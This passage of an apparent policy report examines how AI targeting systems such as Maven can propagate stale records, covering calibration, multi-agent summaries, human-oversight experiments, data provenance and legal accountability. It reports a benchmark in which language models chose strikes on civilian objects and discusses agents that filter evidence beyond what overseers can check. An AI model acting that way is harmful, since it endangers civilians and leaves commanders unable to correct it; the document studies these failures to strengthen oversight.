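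Some AI systems divide a task among several agents, which are programs built on language models that pass their results to one another. According to Albergotti, language models in Maven similarly summarise documents and pass the results on. Each summary can drop a caveat. For example, "Army vehicle workshop, remark dated 2016, low confidence" may become "army vehicle workshop", leaving the next agent no date to check. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping a warning (an illustrative figure), about a third of the warnings would be lost after four summaries (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34).

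Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested part of this problem in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, using one model at a time rather than a chain of agents. They gave seven small open models an invented series of risk readings and a written summary that pointed to the opposite conclusion, then asked whether the risk would soon be high or low. Only one source was right in each case. Qwen models tended to follow the numbers, while Llama and Mistral models leaned more towards the text. Most models did better when the correct source came last in the prompt.

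The models followed the more recent source more consistently than they followed warnings about reliability. They also tended to rely too much on an outside tool's forecast, even though the prompt explained that the tool had analysed the same observations the model could see. An agent might likewise treat another agent's summary of a record as extra evidence for that record.

### What a confidence score measures

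Classifiers usually attach a confidence score to each answer. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right:

P(correct | score = p) = p

If a model is calibrated, 95% of the buildings it marks as military with 95% confidence are military. This rate describes the group as a whole. If the model gives 1,000 buildings that score and 950 are military, it is perfectly calibrated at that score, even if the other 50 are all former barracks that now house schools.

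Calibration also depends on the labels that engineers use to measure it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, and 950 match the database. If one in ten of the matching entries is out of date because the building is now civilian, only 855 of those 950 answers are right. The model is then overconfident, even though it appears calibrated when checked against the database.

A language model that reads a record may give a high confidence score only because the record is clear. The entry "Army vehicle workshop" is unambiguous, so the model can be confident about what it describes, but that confidence is not evidence that the army is still there.

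Wrong labels can also make scores too low. Suppose a model that chooses between two categories is right 90% of the time, and engineers test it against labels of which a random 20% are wrong. The model agrees with the labels in only 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so the engineers would wrongly reduce its confidence to 74%. If they know the labels' error rate, e, they can recover the true accuracy:

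(observed agreement − e) ÷ (1 − 2e) = (0.74 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6 = 0.9

In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) developed more general corrections of this kind and tested them on medical images. Penso found that wrong labels disrupt calibration more than they disrupt training. The simple formula works only for random errors. If a classifier learned from the same stale records that engineers use to test it, it will agree with those records too often and its scores will be too high. Penso also found that methods for calibrating a model in a new setting without fresh labels often fail when that setting is very different from the original.

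Hospitals can use confidence scores to decide which images a doctor should review, and Penso warns that a confident mistake could be disastrous if it skips review. An army that sent only low-confidence targets to human reviewers would take a similar risk, because a target based on an outdated but clearly worded record could receive a high score and go unreviewed.

### Models that catch mistakes

Disagreement between a model and a label can also reveal that the label is wrong. Northcutt and colleagues found label errors by having software predict the labels in each test set and flag those that fitted the predictions poorly. People then reviewed the flagged items, or a sample of them in the largest sets, and confirmed an average of 51% as errors. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, reviewers looked at 5,440 flagged pictures instead of all 50,000 and confirmed 2,916 errors. Nobody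 reviewed the unflagged pictures, so the number of errors the software missed is unknown.

The building experiment gave similar results. The best method Nogueira and colleagues tested took a vote among ten versions of a model on where the buildings were, then ranked the pictures by how far their labels differed from the vote. The ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the true order, where 1 is perfect, although the models had learned from the damaged labels. The method worked best for deleted and invented buildings. When the researchers trained one model on only the better half of the pictures, its score rose from 78.3 to 80.3.

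However, Nogueira and colleagues introduced label errors at random, and they caution that real errors may follow a pattern. In the bus garage example, a classifier trained on 60 military and 40 civilian labels would tend to predict "military". A program that flags labels the classifier disagrees with would then flag the 40 correct civilian labels and miss the 40 wrong military ones.

Language models can also find mistakes. Liu and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their system's judgement differed from the reference answer, and found that the reference answer was wrong in 28 of them, sometimes because it was out of date.

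These results support Albergotti's argument that AI would be unlikely to make the mistake made at Minab, but only if the model can compare the military entry with another source, such as the school's website. Palantir's later addition to Maven, which looks for inconsistencies in intelligence, could help if it draws on sources outside the database.

### From the laboratory to classified systems

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), the best-known public benchmark of language models choosing targets, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. These are failures of judgement, which better records alone would not fix, and the benchmark does not measure how models respond to wrong records.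 Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

The same caution applies to the figures from the other experiments. GPT-5.5's failure on 74 of 83 medical questions does not show how often Maven would repeat a stale record. A military system may retrieve several sources, check recent imagery or use a model specially trained to question old entries. Newer models may also handle dates better, though Ahmed and colleagues found no consistent benefit from larger ones. But wartime data may be messier than the short, tidy documents in these tests, and an enemy may try to deceive the system.

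The mechanisms in these experiments are more likely to apply to military systems than the percentages are. Any classifier that learns from consistently wrong labels will tend to reproduce them, and a language model with no other information about a building has little basis for rejecting the building's record. A military could measure how often this happens in its own system by taking a few hundred old entries for buildings whose use has since changed, giving them to the system with and without a recent picture, and counting how often the answer changes.

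## Experiments on people who check machine recommendations

Human approval protects a school from a mistaken strike only if reviewers notice that the recommendation is wrong. What they need in order to notice depends on how it went wrong.

Most experiments test only whether people notice when software misreads its data, though writers often cite them as evidence about human review in general. Suppose software marks a town's bus garage as an army workshop. If it misread a clear, recent picture, a reviewer can see the buses in the same picture. But if it correctly read a false database entry, the reviewer will need another source to catch the error, because the entry will match what the software reported.

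Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias leads them to follow its wrong advice, or to do nothing because it gave no alert. Reviewers show algorithm aversion when they reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement, even with evidence that the machine is more reliable.

### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features hidden.

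After most answers, participants received advice. The researchers described its source as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep or change their answer.

Participants changed their first answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, which understates the advice's influence. Because there were only two possible answers, about half of the random advice would have agreed with their first answer. If participants changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them, they did so in nearly half of the rounds with contradictory advice.

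Among people who received AI advice, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. People who had done well during practice also switched less often.

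A switch is not necessarily a mistake, since half of the advice was right. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Many therefore had little reason to stick with their first answer, though a trained analyst might have more.

### The West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main results use only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

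| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted figures account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. But the cadets all attended one American academy and took the test three years after the public, who came from nine countries, and the figures don't adjust for these differences. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it.

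The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The paper's tables give higher overall switching rates than its text (14% rather than 6.5% for cadets, and 23% rather than 11.6% for the public), but cadets switched less often than the public in both.

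The results on algorithm aversion are much weaker than they look. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and that cadets were no better than the public in this respect. But the percentages behind this conclusion seem to include every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right, received correct advice and kept their answer would then count as averse to it.

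About half of the rounds had correct advice. If cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice, they already agreed with correct advice in about 38% of all rounds (0.5 × 0.77), which leaves about 6% in which they actually rejected it. For the public, the same calculation gives 26% agreement and 19% rejection. Time limits probably made first answers less accurate than during practice, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that the cadets may have been better than the public at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice.

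Kahn and colleagues also cite the USS Vincennes incident as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected that identification. The navy's investigation does not support this, because the crew entered the aircraft's identity themselves and Aegis did not generate an identification that they could reject.

Participants could not make errors of omission, because they could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The experiment also did not test for false records, since the picture of the aircraft was always genuine. A careful participant could catch wrong advice by looking at the picture again, whereas the officers who reviewed the Minab target would have needed to doubt the file itself.

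### Time, workload and the cost of disagreeing

Participants in these aircraft tests had seconds to decide. +972 Magazine's sources said some officers who approved targets in Gaza also had seconds, but Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such quick decisions were probably incorrect.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology specialists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The specialists first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time limits did not make this more frequent, but they made the resulting errors larger because the specialists moved further towards the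 AI's number when hurried.

Earlier studies of time pressure and workload have conflicting results. Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, put 40 US Air Force officers and trainees in a simulator where they directed aircraft using a computer's recommendations. Half read that an attack on the system had made the recommendations unreliable, and half had about two and a half times as many aircraft to handle as the rest. People who trusted the system less generally accepted fewer of its recommendations, but this link was weaker under the heavier load, so a busy officer may use a system despite knowing it is unreliable. *Differences in Trust Between Human and Automated Decision Aids* reports that 126 people choosing a route for a military convoy trusted automation less as their workload rose. Neither experiment measured whether people found errors in the data.

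People can also accept more machine errors when correcting them takes extra effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. The second group accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other personal characteristics, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors.

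A similar imbalance exists in targeting, where a targeteer who agrees with a database entry can carry on, but one who disagrees has to send a change request to another office. To even this out, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give written reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and that managers audit a sample of the agreements. It also recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's. Forming a judgement first may help, but it is not enough on its own, since participants in both the aircraft and the pathology experiments did so and some still gave up correct answers.

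### Confidence, alternatives and explanations

In the aircraft experiments, "high confidence" meant only that the researchers had described the adviser as well tested. Participants did not see a score for each aircraft, so the results don't show how an officer would react to a screen that reads "95% military".

An experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) is closer to how an army might use such scores, because it covers 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, the kind a system might pass to a person. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. They did much better than unaided people on the questions the model got right, but no better on those it got wrong. Sending doubtful cases to a person is therefore less of a safeguard if that person sees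 the machine's answer first.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Participants missed small errors that had large effects when they reviewed a long list of the agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their answers, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

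A display of assumptions might still help a reviewer find a false record if it included the line "assumes that the 2016 entry is current". The reviewer would then know what to check, though not whether the assumption was true.

### When the data underneath are wrong

Most research on human oversight of AI is theory or controlled studies with artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). An accident at a child-welfare hotline provided a rare test in real work, one that involved wrong data rather than a misreading. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied 11,802 reports of possible abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016 the county had introduced software that scored each case from 1 to 20 to help staff decide whether to investigate. It marked the highest-risk cases as "mandatory",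 and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

A fault caused some database searches to return zeros instead of real information, such as a family's history with the welfare services. The model processed these inputs correctly but produced wrong scores. The researchers later calculated the correct scores.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They did better when the software had underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers' visits later supported these choices, because more than half of the underestimated cases that staff investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

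The staff seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the fault. They heard the calls themselves and could open the original records, which still held the right information. They had also learned to judge cases before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, but they analysed the decisions afterwards and could not test each factor separately.

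The results are less reassuring for targeting than they first appear. Staff were best at noticing danger the software had missed, but a wrong strike begins with the opposite error, a false positive. Except among the highest scores, staff showed no clear ability to spot cases where the software had exaggerated the risk, and they still investigated more than half of the cases wrongly marked as mandatory. The most important difference is that the hotline's original records were correct, whereas most accounts say the original record at Minab was wrong, so opening it would have confirmed the mistake.

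Older research on databases examines false records more directly, though without AI. Klein, Goodhue and Davis (1997), in *Can humans detect errors in data?*, noted that earlier studies had found users poor at detecting data errors. Klein (2001), in *Detecting errors in data*, argued that people's success depends partly on how common they expect errors to be. If so, analysts who rarely hear about mistakes in their database may be less likely to find them.

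Biros, George and Zmud (2002), in *Inducing sensitivity to deception in order to improve decision making performance*, tested ways to prepare professionals for data that somebody might have manipulated. Ordinary training did not help them find the false data, but warnings about data quality did. Warnings combined with training just before the task also helped, but led to more false alarms. People who found more of the false data made more accurate decisions and took longer over each problem. The warnings that reportedly appeared in American databases before the Iran war might therefore have helped if analysts had had time to act on them.

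None of these studies gave military reviewers an AI recommendation based on a false target record. The hotline study is the closest, and it suggests people can compensate for wrong data when they have independent information, know how to use it and have time to check it.

### Agents that choose the evidence

AI may soon decide which information a reviewer sees. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers language-model agents that combine battlefield information. A commander might tell such an agent to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent would then decide which sensors to use, how to reconcile conflicting reports, how much confidence is enough, and when to consult a person.

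Davidovic argues that human judgement counts only if it helps to explain why a force struck one target and not another. If the agent selected and interpreted the evidence, its choices mostly explain the strike, even if a commander gave the final order. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld the man's alibi.

Commanders have always depended on staff to filter information. Kahn and colleagues cite a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 people to do work that 20 people could later do about as well with Maven. No commander could have read everything those 2,000 people read. The police officer in Davidovic's example is also a human filter. No AI was involved before the Belgrade bombing, when one intelligence officer chose a building without explaining the choice, which led every later reviewer to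 judge the wrong place.

The reply shows that filtering is not new, but it doesn't show that replacing the people who do it is harmless. A large staff includes people who happen to know things that are not in the file, like the officer who telephoned Naples because he remembered a different address. A staff of 20 people and an agent is less likely to include someone with that kind of knowledge. Davidovic adds that language models are opaque and partly random, and that an agent's accumulated memory can change how it interprets an order. People could not follow the agent's choices in real time without relying on another AI system.

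An agent could also be a better filter than a tired staff officer, because it could search more sources and keep a record of everything it read and rejected. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using such agents, so the argument rests on how they would work, not on known failures. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and recommends more testing, along with fixed limits that no language model interprets.

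A reviewer's ability to catch a wrong recommendation depends largely on access to the information the agent left out. The hotline staff could open the county's records and listen to the caller, and they used both to overrule a score. A commander who sees only the agent's summary has nothing to check it against, and would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew that saw only a missile symbol.

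## Audits of data provenance in targeting

Data provenance is the history of who made a record, when and from what source, and what anyone has changed since. A commander can check an AI system's summary only if somebody has kept this history for the record behind it. A reviewer could use it to find, for example, that a building's military label is based on a single old photograph.

No public audit has measured how many American target records have a traceable history. Auditors have examined the programme to replace the main database, and two researchers have examined the rules for buying military AI. Most of what is known about the changes after the Minab strike comes from one Bloomberg report.

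### The MIDB and its late replacement

In 2019 the House intelligence committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the DIA was replacing the MIDB. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) describes a database that was over 20 years old and could no longer meet demand. It could not store everything that forces needed, and it relied heavily on manual updates. A building's entry would normally change only if an analyst noticed that the building had changed and corrected the entry.

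Hundreds of other intelligence, planning and operations systems connected to the MIDB, so a wrong label could spread to many of them. The DIA planned only limited software improvements, and no significant upgrade, during the transition to the MIDB's replacement. That makes sense for a database about to be shut down, but much less sense if the replacement is late.

The replacement is the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS. The DIA wanted it to take in data automatically, include publicly available information and detect anomalies. Workshops with future users produced more than 900 requirements. One was that MARS should show how activity at a facility varies over time, so that analysts would know what was normal there. This could make a school easy to recognise, because children fill the yard on term-time mornings and are away in the summer.

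GAO also found risks in the new design. Only certain offices may change MIDB records, but the DIA wanted to let anyone in the defence intelligence community add or update records in MARS. It was unclear how anyone would check these entries promptly. Open editing would have let the analyst who noticed the changes at Minab correct the record directly, but it would also let a careless analyst record a clinic as a barracks.

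Cost was another concern. The Joint Staff estimated that modernising just three targeting systems to use everything MARS was meant to offer would cost $155 million. Officials said this was more than the systems would need to keep reading the data already in the MIDB.

GAO did not test whether the records were accurate, and pandemic restrictions kept it from analysing classified data on cost and schedule. Its only recommendation was that the DIA develop a comprehensive plan for consulting the system's users. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented after the DIA issued such a plan in June 2021, so the closure is not evidence that the database was fixed.

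The Los Angeles Times, rather than GAO, reported another serious defect. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, analysts keep information in two or more databases that have no link to the official list of targets and never had one. The tool that held the 2019 note about the Minab school was probably one of them. A military label could therefore spread from the MIDB to hundreds of systems, while a doubt recorded in an unconnected database could not automatically reach the MIDB. The problem is older than the Iran war, since some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

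It is unclear whether MARS has replaced the MIDB. Route Fifty's *DIA preps for next-gen data environment* (2019) reported that the DIA planned to start building the system in fiscal 2020. In Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*, programme head Katherine Bukolt said MARS was on track to be fully operational in early 2026, when the agency would retire the MIDB. The war with Iran began around then, and CNN's sources described warnings in both systems, which suggests both were in use. The Decoder reports that the transition is years behind schedule. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson pointed to its analysts' thorough work.

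### Rules for buying AI

An army that trains its own classifier also needs a history of the training labels. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the Pentagon's rules for buying software would require a programme to keep one.

Researchers invented a programme to buy an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a person. They took it through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software, in five episodes: obtaining and labelling data, testing, security and traceability, upkeep, and human oversight. In each episode, they looked for rules specifying what the programme's staff should record or decide, and rated the coverage explicit, partial or absent. They did the same for an invented flight planner, a conventional program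 that does not learn from examples, to separate problems specific to AI from general vagueness in the rules.

Testing got the only explicit rating, and that rating depended on supplementary guidance that staff would have to find for themselves. The other four ratings were partial. The rules require a programme to protect its data and secure the right to use it, but they do not clearly require it to specify where training data came from, how accurate the labels must be or how to track versions of a dataset. They also do not clearly require a record linking each released model to the data and settings that produced it. Without that record, Lugo and Davis argue, staff may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from poisoned data, a compromised model or an attack on the code.

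The same rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, because it relies on established data with designated owners. But designating an owner only establishes whom to ask about an entry, not whether the entry is true. MIDB records have designated owners too, and by most accounts one of those records still described the Minab school as military.

One of the two researchers, who has worked in defence acquisition, made all the ratings, so we don't know whether a second reader would have agreed. The study also covers written rules rather than practice, and a programme office might keep excellent records that no rule requires. Its findings apply less directly to Maven, because Lugo and Davis treat large Palantir contracts as a separate kind of purchase, based on licences for a ready-made platform.

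One proposal is that each AI programme's plans include an annex on its data, and that the rules make the link from data to model mandatory. Otherwise the buyer has to know what to ask for. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the Pentagon, saying that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

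### Maven after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's September reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source intelligence, such as public websites and maps, and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

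These changes address real weaknesses. According to military experts who spoke to Albergotti, reviewers used to request a software comparison of old and new images only after they had noticed something odd. If Maven now checks every planned target for inconsistencies, finding them no longer depends on a reviewer noticing something first. The open-source material may matter even more, because the school's website was evidence independent of the military record. The Decoder describes a similar idea from targeting experts, an automatic cross-check against services such as Google Maps that would refer anomalies to a person.

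Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself. If it flags a school mislabeled as a military site, an analyst may take the building off the current target list, but the label stays in the database until the responsible office changes it. Another command could later nominate the building from the same entry. Officials also stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own, so a flag has no effect unless someone acts on it.

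If software could overwrite the database, a faulty algorithm could relabel hundreds of buildings before anyone noticed, and an enemy could protect a missile depot by entering a fake school at its address. It would be safer to let any person or program attach a dispute that every user would see immediately, but let only the responsible office change the label.

Nobody has reported how often Maven's new flags are right or how many false entries they miss. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody will check the results afterwards, since a military that doesn't check can't know whether its tools have made things better or worse.

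### A record with its history attached

Take the vehicle workshop in the army depot again, and suppose that the army left in 2017 and a primary school opened in the building a year later. In early 2026, a record with full provenance might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Army vehicle workshop |
| Source | One satellite image and one agent's report |
| Last observation | Function: June 2016. Coordinate: May 2023 |
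| Author | Responsible office, 2016; reworded in 2023 |
| Dissenting notes | 2019: analyst at another agency reports a playground. Unresolved |
| Expiry date | June 2019, unless somebody observes the function again |
| Downstream copies | Regional target list, two war plans, an ally's database, one set of training data |

The source field would show the vetting agencies that they were all relying on the same image and report. It would not reveal the school, because both were correct in 2016. It would help more with a label error, since a reviewer could open the original image and see that the "army" vehicles were buses. Filling in the field takes a minute or two and causes no false alarms.

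The dates of last observation separate checks of the building's position from checks of its use, which are easy to confuse. Its position was last confirmed in 2023 and its use in 2016. If the entry had only the usual revision date, the rewording would make the evidence of the building's use look seven years newer than it is. With a separate date for function, a command could list within seconds every target whose use nobody had confirmed for three years, though an analyst would still have to look at each one.

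A reviewer who doubts a record can use its author field to find out whom to ask. Listing an office is more useful than listing a person, because analysts change jobs. The field takes almost no effort to fill in, but it helps only reviewers who already have a doubt.

The dissenting note would probably help this school the most, because everyone who opened the record would see that the note mentioned a playground. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns and what review follows. One possible rule would suspend the target until the responsible office had answered the note. Some notes would be wrong. If analysts disputed 5% of 10,000 records and each answer took two hours, the office would spend 1,000 hours on them, and commanders would be unable to strike some valid targets while they waited.

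Secrecy complicates this, because the analyst may have learned of the playground from a source that most users of the record are not allowed to know about. GAO also found that the MIDB had only a limited ability to pass data between networks with different classification levels. A marker reading "function disputed" could cross between networks without the reasons behind it.

An expiry date works even if nobody has noticed anything. Its main cost is the rechecking.

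### The cost of rechecking

To estimate that cost, suppose that a command holds 10,000 records of military buildings. As in the earlier model, 2% of the buildings change their use each year, and one change in ten produces a protected site. Analysts recheck each record when it expires, spend half an hour on it and always notice a change. If they spread the work evenly and each record is valid for T years, the average share of outdated records is:

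1 − (1 − e^(−0.02T)) ÷ 0.02T

| Valid for | Rechecks a year | Hours a year | Protected buildings listed as military, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10 |
| 3 years | 3,333 | 1,667 | 29 |
| 7 years | 1,429 | 714 | 67 |

Even yearly rechecks would need only about three full-time analysts. That number would rise to about 24 if each recheck took four hours because the analyst had to order a new image and consult a second source. The work would also be dull, and analysts may stop looking carefully if they rarely find anything. With a three-year limit, they would find a protected building in only about one recheck in 170.

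A scheduled recheck also has to happen before the strike. According to The New Arab, the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Iran war were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. A lock that kept expired targets off the strike list would be harder to bypass than a warning.

If 300 of 1,000 targets had expired on the eve of a war, rechecking them at half an hour each would take 150 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 19 analysts. Cloud or a shortage of satellites could make the delay much longer, and commanders would probably want the power to override the lock for an urgent target. Larger campaigns also need more rechecks. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American think tank CSIS, says that US forces struck ten times as many targets on the first day of the Iran war as they could have before Maven.

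Automatic flags could direct analysts to the most doubtful records. Among 1,000 records that nobody has checked for seven years, about 13 would now describe protected buildings. If software flagged 90% of those and 5% of the rest, it would produce about 61 flags, of which about 12 would be correct. The false alarms might include an army driving school that a public map lists as a school. Checking the flagged records would take about 31 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list.

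The flags would save a lot of checking, but on average they would miss one protected building or slightly more. Staff who treated unflagged records as cleared, as some at Central Command reportedly did, would leave that building on the target list. Flags are therefore better for deciding which records to check first than for deciding which to skip.

### Recalling a wrong label

Once the responsible office accepts that the workshop is now a school, the correction must reach the regional target list, both war plans, the ally's database and the no-strike list. Analysts must also redo the estimates of civilian harm for neighbouring targets, because strikes on them could now harm children at the school.

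When an office corrects a label, it needs confirmation from every system that holds a copy, because some may fail to update after the notice goes out. If 300 systems hold copies and each independently has a 99% chance of updating correctly, an average of three will keep the old label, and the chance that all 300 will update is only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The office can find missing confirmations by checking those it has received against its list of downstream copies.

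Instead of keeping copies, each system could look up the master record whenever it needs the data. GAO describes software interfaces planned for MARS that could give users updates in real time. Both corrections and mistakes would then reach every connected user at once. Units near the fighting may also lack the bandwidth, and the DIA had no solution to this problem in 2020. A ship could instead carry a date-stamped copy and request corrections shortly before launching a missile.

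Maven may have made recalls easier by reducing the number of places where an old copy can survive. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). But more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and if any of them has pasted the old label into a slide or a spreadsheet, correcting it in Maven will not change that copy.

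A log of copies would also have helped the Minab investigators, who were still unsure in March how the old data had reached Central Command. Central Command received the inquiry's findings in April, but an official quoted by Egypt Independent said that what had happened needed further examination. A complete log could have shown within minutes when the label arrived and where it came from, though not why reviewers had left it in place.

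Models are harder to correct than databases. If a language model looks up the building, correcting the master record is enough, unless the system has stored an old copy or summary. If a classifier was trained on the old label, engineers must first identify which versions were trained on that record. This requires a link between each record and the model versions trained on it, which Lugo and Davis found the rules do not clearly require. Engineers must then correct the label, retrain the model, test it on the school and similar buildings, and install the new version wherever the old one runs, including on units with poor connections.

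Retraining after every correction would waste effort, because a single label among many usually makes little difference. Engineers could collect corrections and retrain at intervals, or sooner if the corrections formed a pattern, such as a dozen former barracks now used as schools. Lugo and Davis say federal guidance allows agencies to plan for returning to an earlier version of the model, but this would not help if that version had been trained on the same wrong label. Until a corrected model is ready, a mislabeled school's best protection is an entry on the no-strike list, because staff must check every target against that list regardless of the classifier's output.

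## Who answers for a strike based on wrong data

Someone must still answer for a wrong strike, even if correcting the record may prevent another. A state can break the law of war by mistake even when no individual has committed a crime, so who should compensate the survivors is a separate question from who should go to prison.

### The duty to check a target

International humanitarian law allows armed forces to attack only combatants and military objectives (the rule of distinction) and requires them to check their targets (the rule of precaution). Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

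The United States and Iran signed the protocol in 1977, but neither has ratified it. Customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, still applies to both. Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, *When Intelligence Fails* (March 2026), and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (March 2026) both treat the duty to verify as part of that law. In its Law of War Manual, the Pentagon accepts a duty to take feasible precautions and, since 2023, has told commanders to presume that a building is civilian unless the information they have indicates otherwise.

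The protocol defines a military objective by what an object contributes "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A former barracks is therefore not a lawful target merely because soldiers used to live there.

Most disputes are about the word "feasible". When Britain ratified the protocol, it took the word to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A headquarters that spends weeks planning to attack a building can check far more than a patrol under fire. Just Security concedes that time and resources count, but argues that the duty requires at least reasonably current data.

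### Honest mistakes

Courts judge commanders on the information they had at the time. The German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops destroy much of northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because he had honestly concluded, from the facts as they appeared to him, that the destruction was necessary.

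Later courts have asked whether the belief was also reasonable. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo. It asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. Lawyers call this person the "reasonable commander". A reasonable commander could believe the army workshop's file and still be wrong if it had recent images and two independent sources. The belief would be much harder to defend if the only evidence was ten years old and there was time to order a new image.

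A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. A mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out that intent. An officer who believes that a school is a naval depot does not intend to attack a school, even if the belief is careless.

Human Rights Watch uses a broader definition of war crimes that includes serious violations committed recklessly, and the Yugoslavia tribunal also treated recklessness as sufficient for some crimes. Lawyers who agree on what happened at Minab can therefore still disagree about whether it was a war crime.

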